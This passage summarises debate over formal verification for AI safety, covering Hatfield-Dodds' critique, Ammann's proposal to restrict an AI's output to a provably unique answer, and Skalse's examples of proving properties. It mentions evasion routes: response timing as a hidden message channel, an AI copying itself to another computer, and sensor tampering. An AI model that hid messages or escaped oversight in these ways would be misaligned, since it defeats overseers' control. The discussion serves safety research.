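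Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports formal verification as one method among several, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that many papers claim too much for it. A commenter under Ammann's post, apparently also Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and informative. The commenter welcomes run-time monitoring but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This last claim goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if something checks them. But the commenter is right that, with monitoring, overall safety depends on the monitor and the backup as well as on the proof.

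Another commenter asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's post offers a partial answer by proposing to limit how much the AI system can communicate. If the verifier requires proof that a solution is correct and unique, the system can only give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. This requires almost no model of the reader's mind. However, few tasks have a single provable solution, and a reader pointed out that the system's response time could carry a hidden message. Ammann considers the framework unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

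In the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter argued that being conservative gains little, because predicting the world at all is the hard part. To screen computer code, for example, a model has to distinguish code with an unknown security flaw from safe code. A partial law that can't distinguish them has to forbid both or allow both. The train is a much easier case, because its distance from the end of the track, its speed and its braking rate are enough to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Skalse's examples for AI systems, such as proving that a system never copies itself to another computer or never tampers with a certain sensor, lie in between. These proofs require a model of the hardware and the network but not of society.
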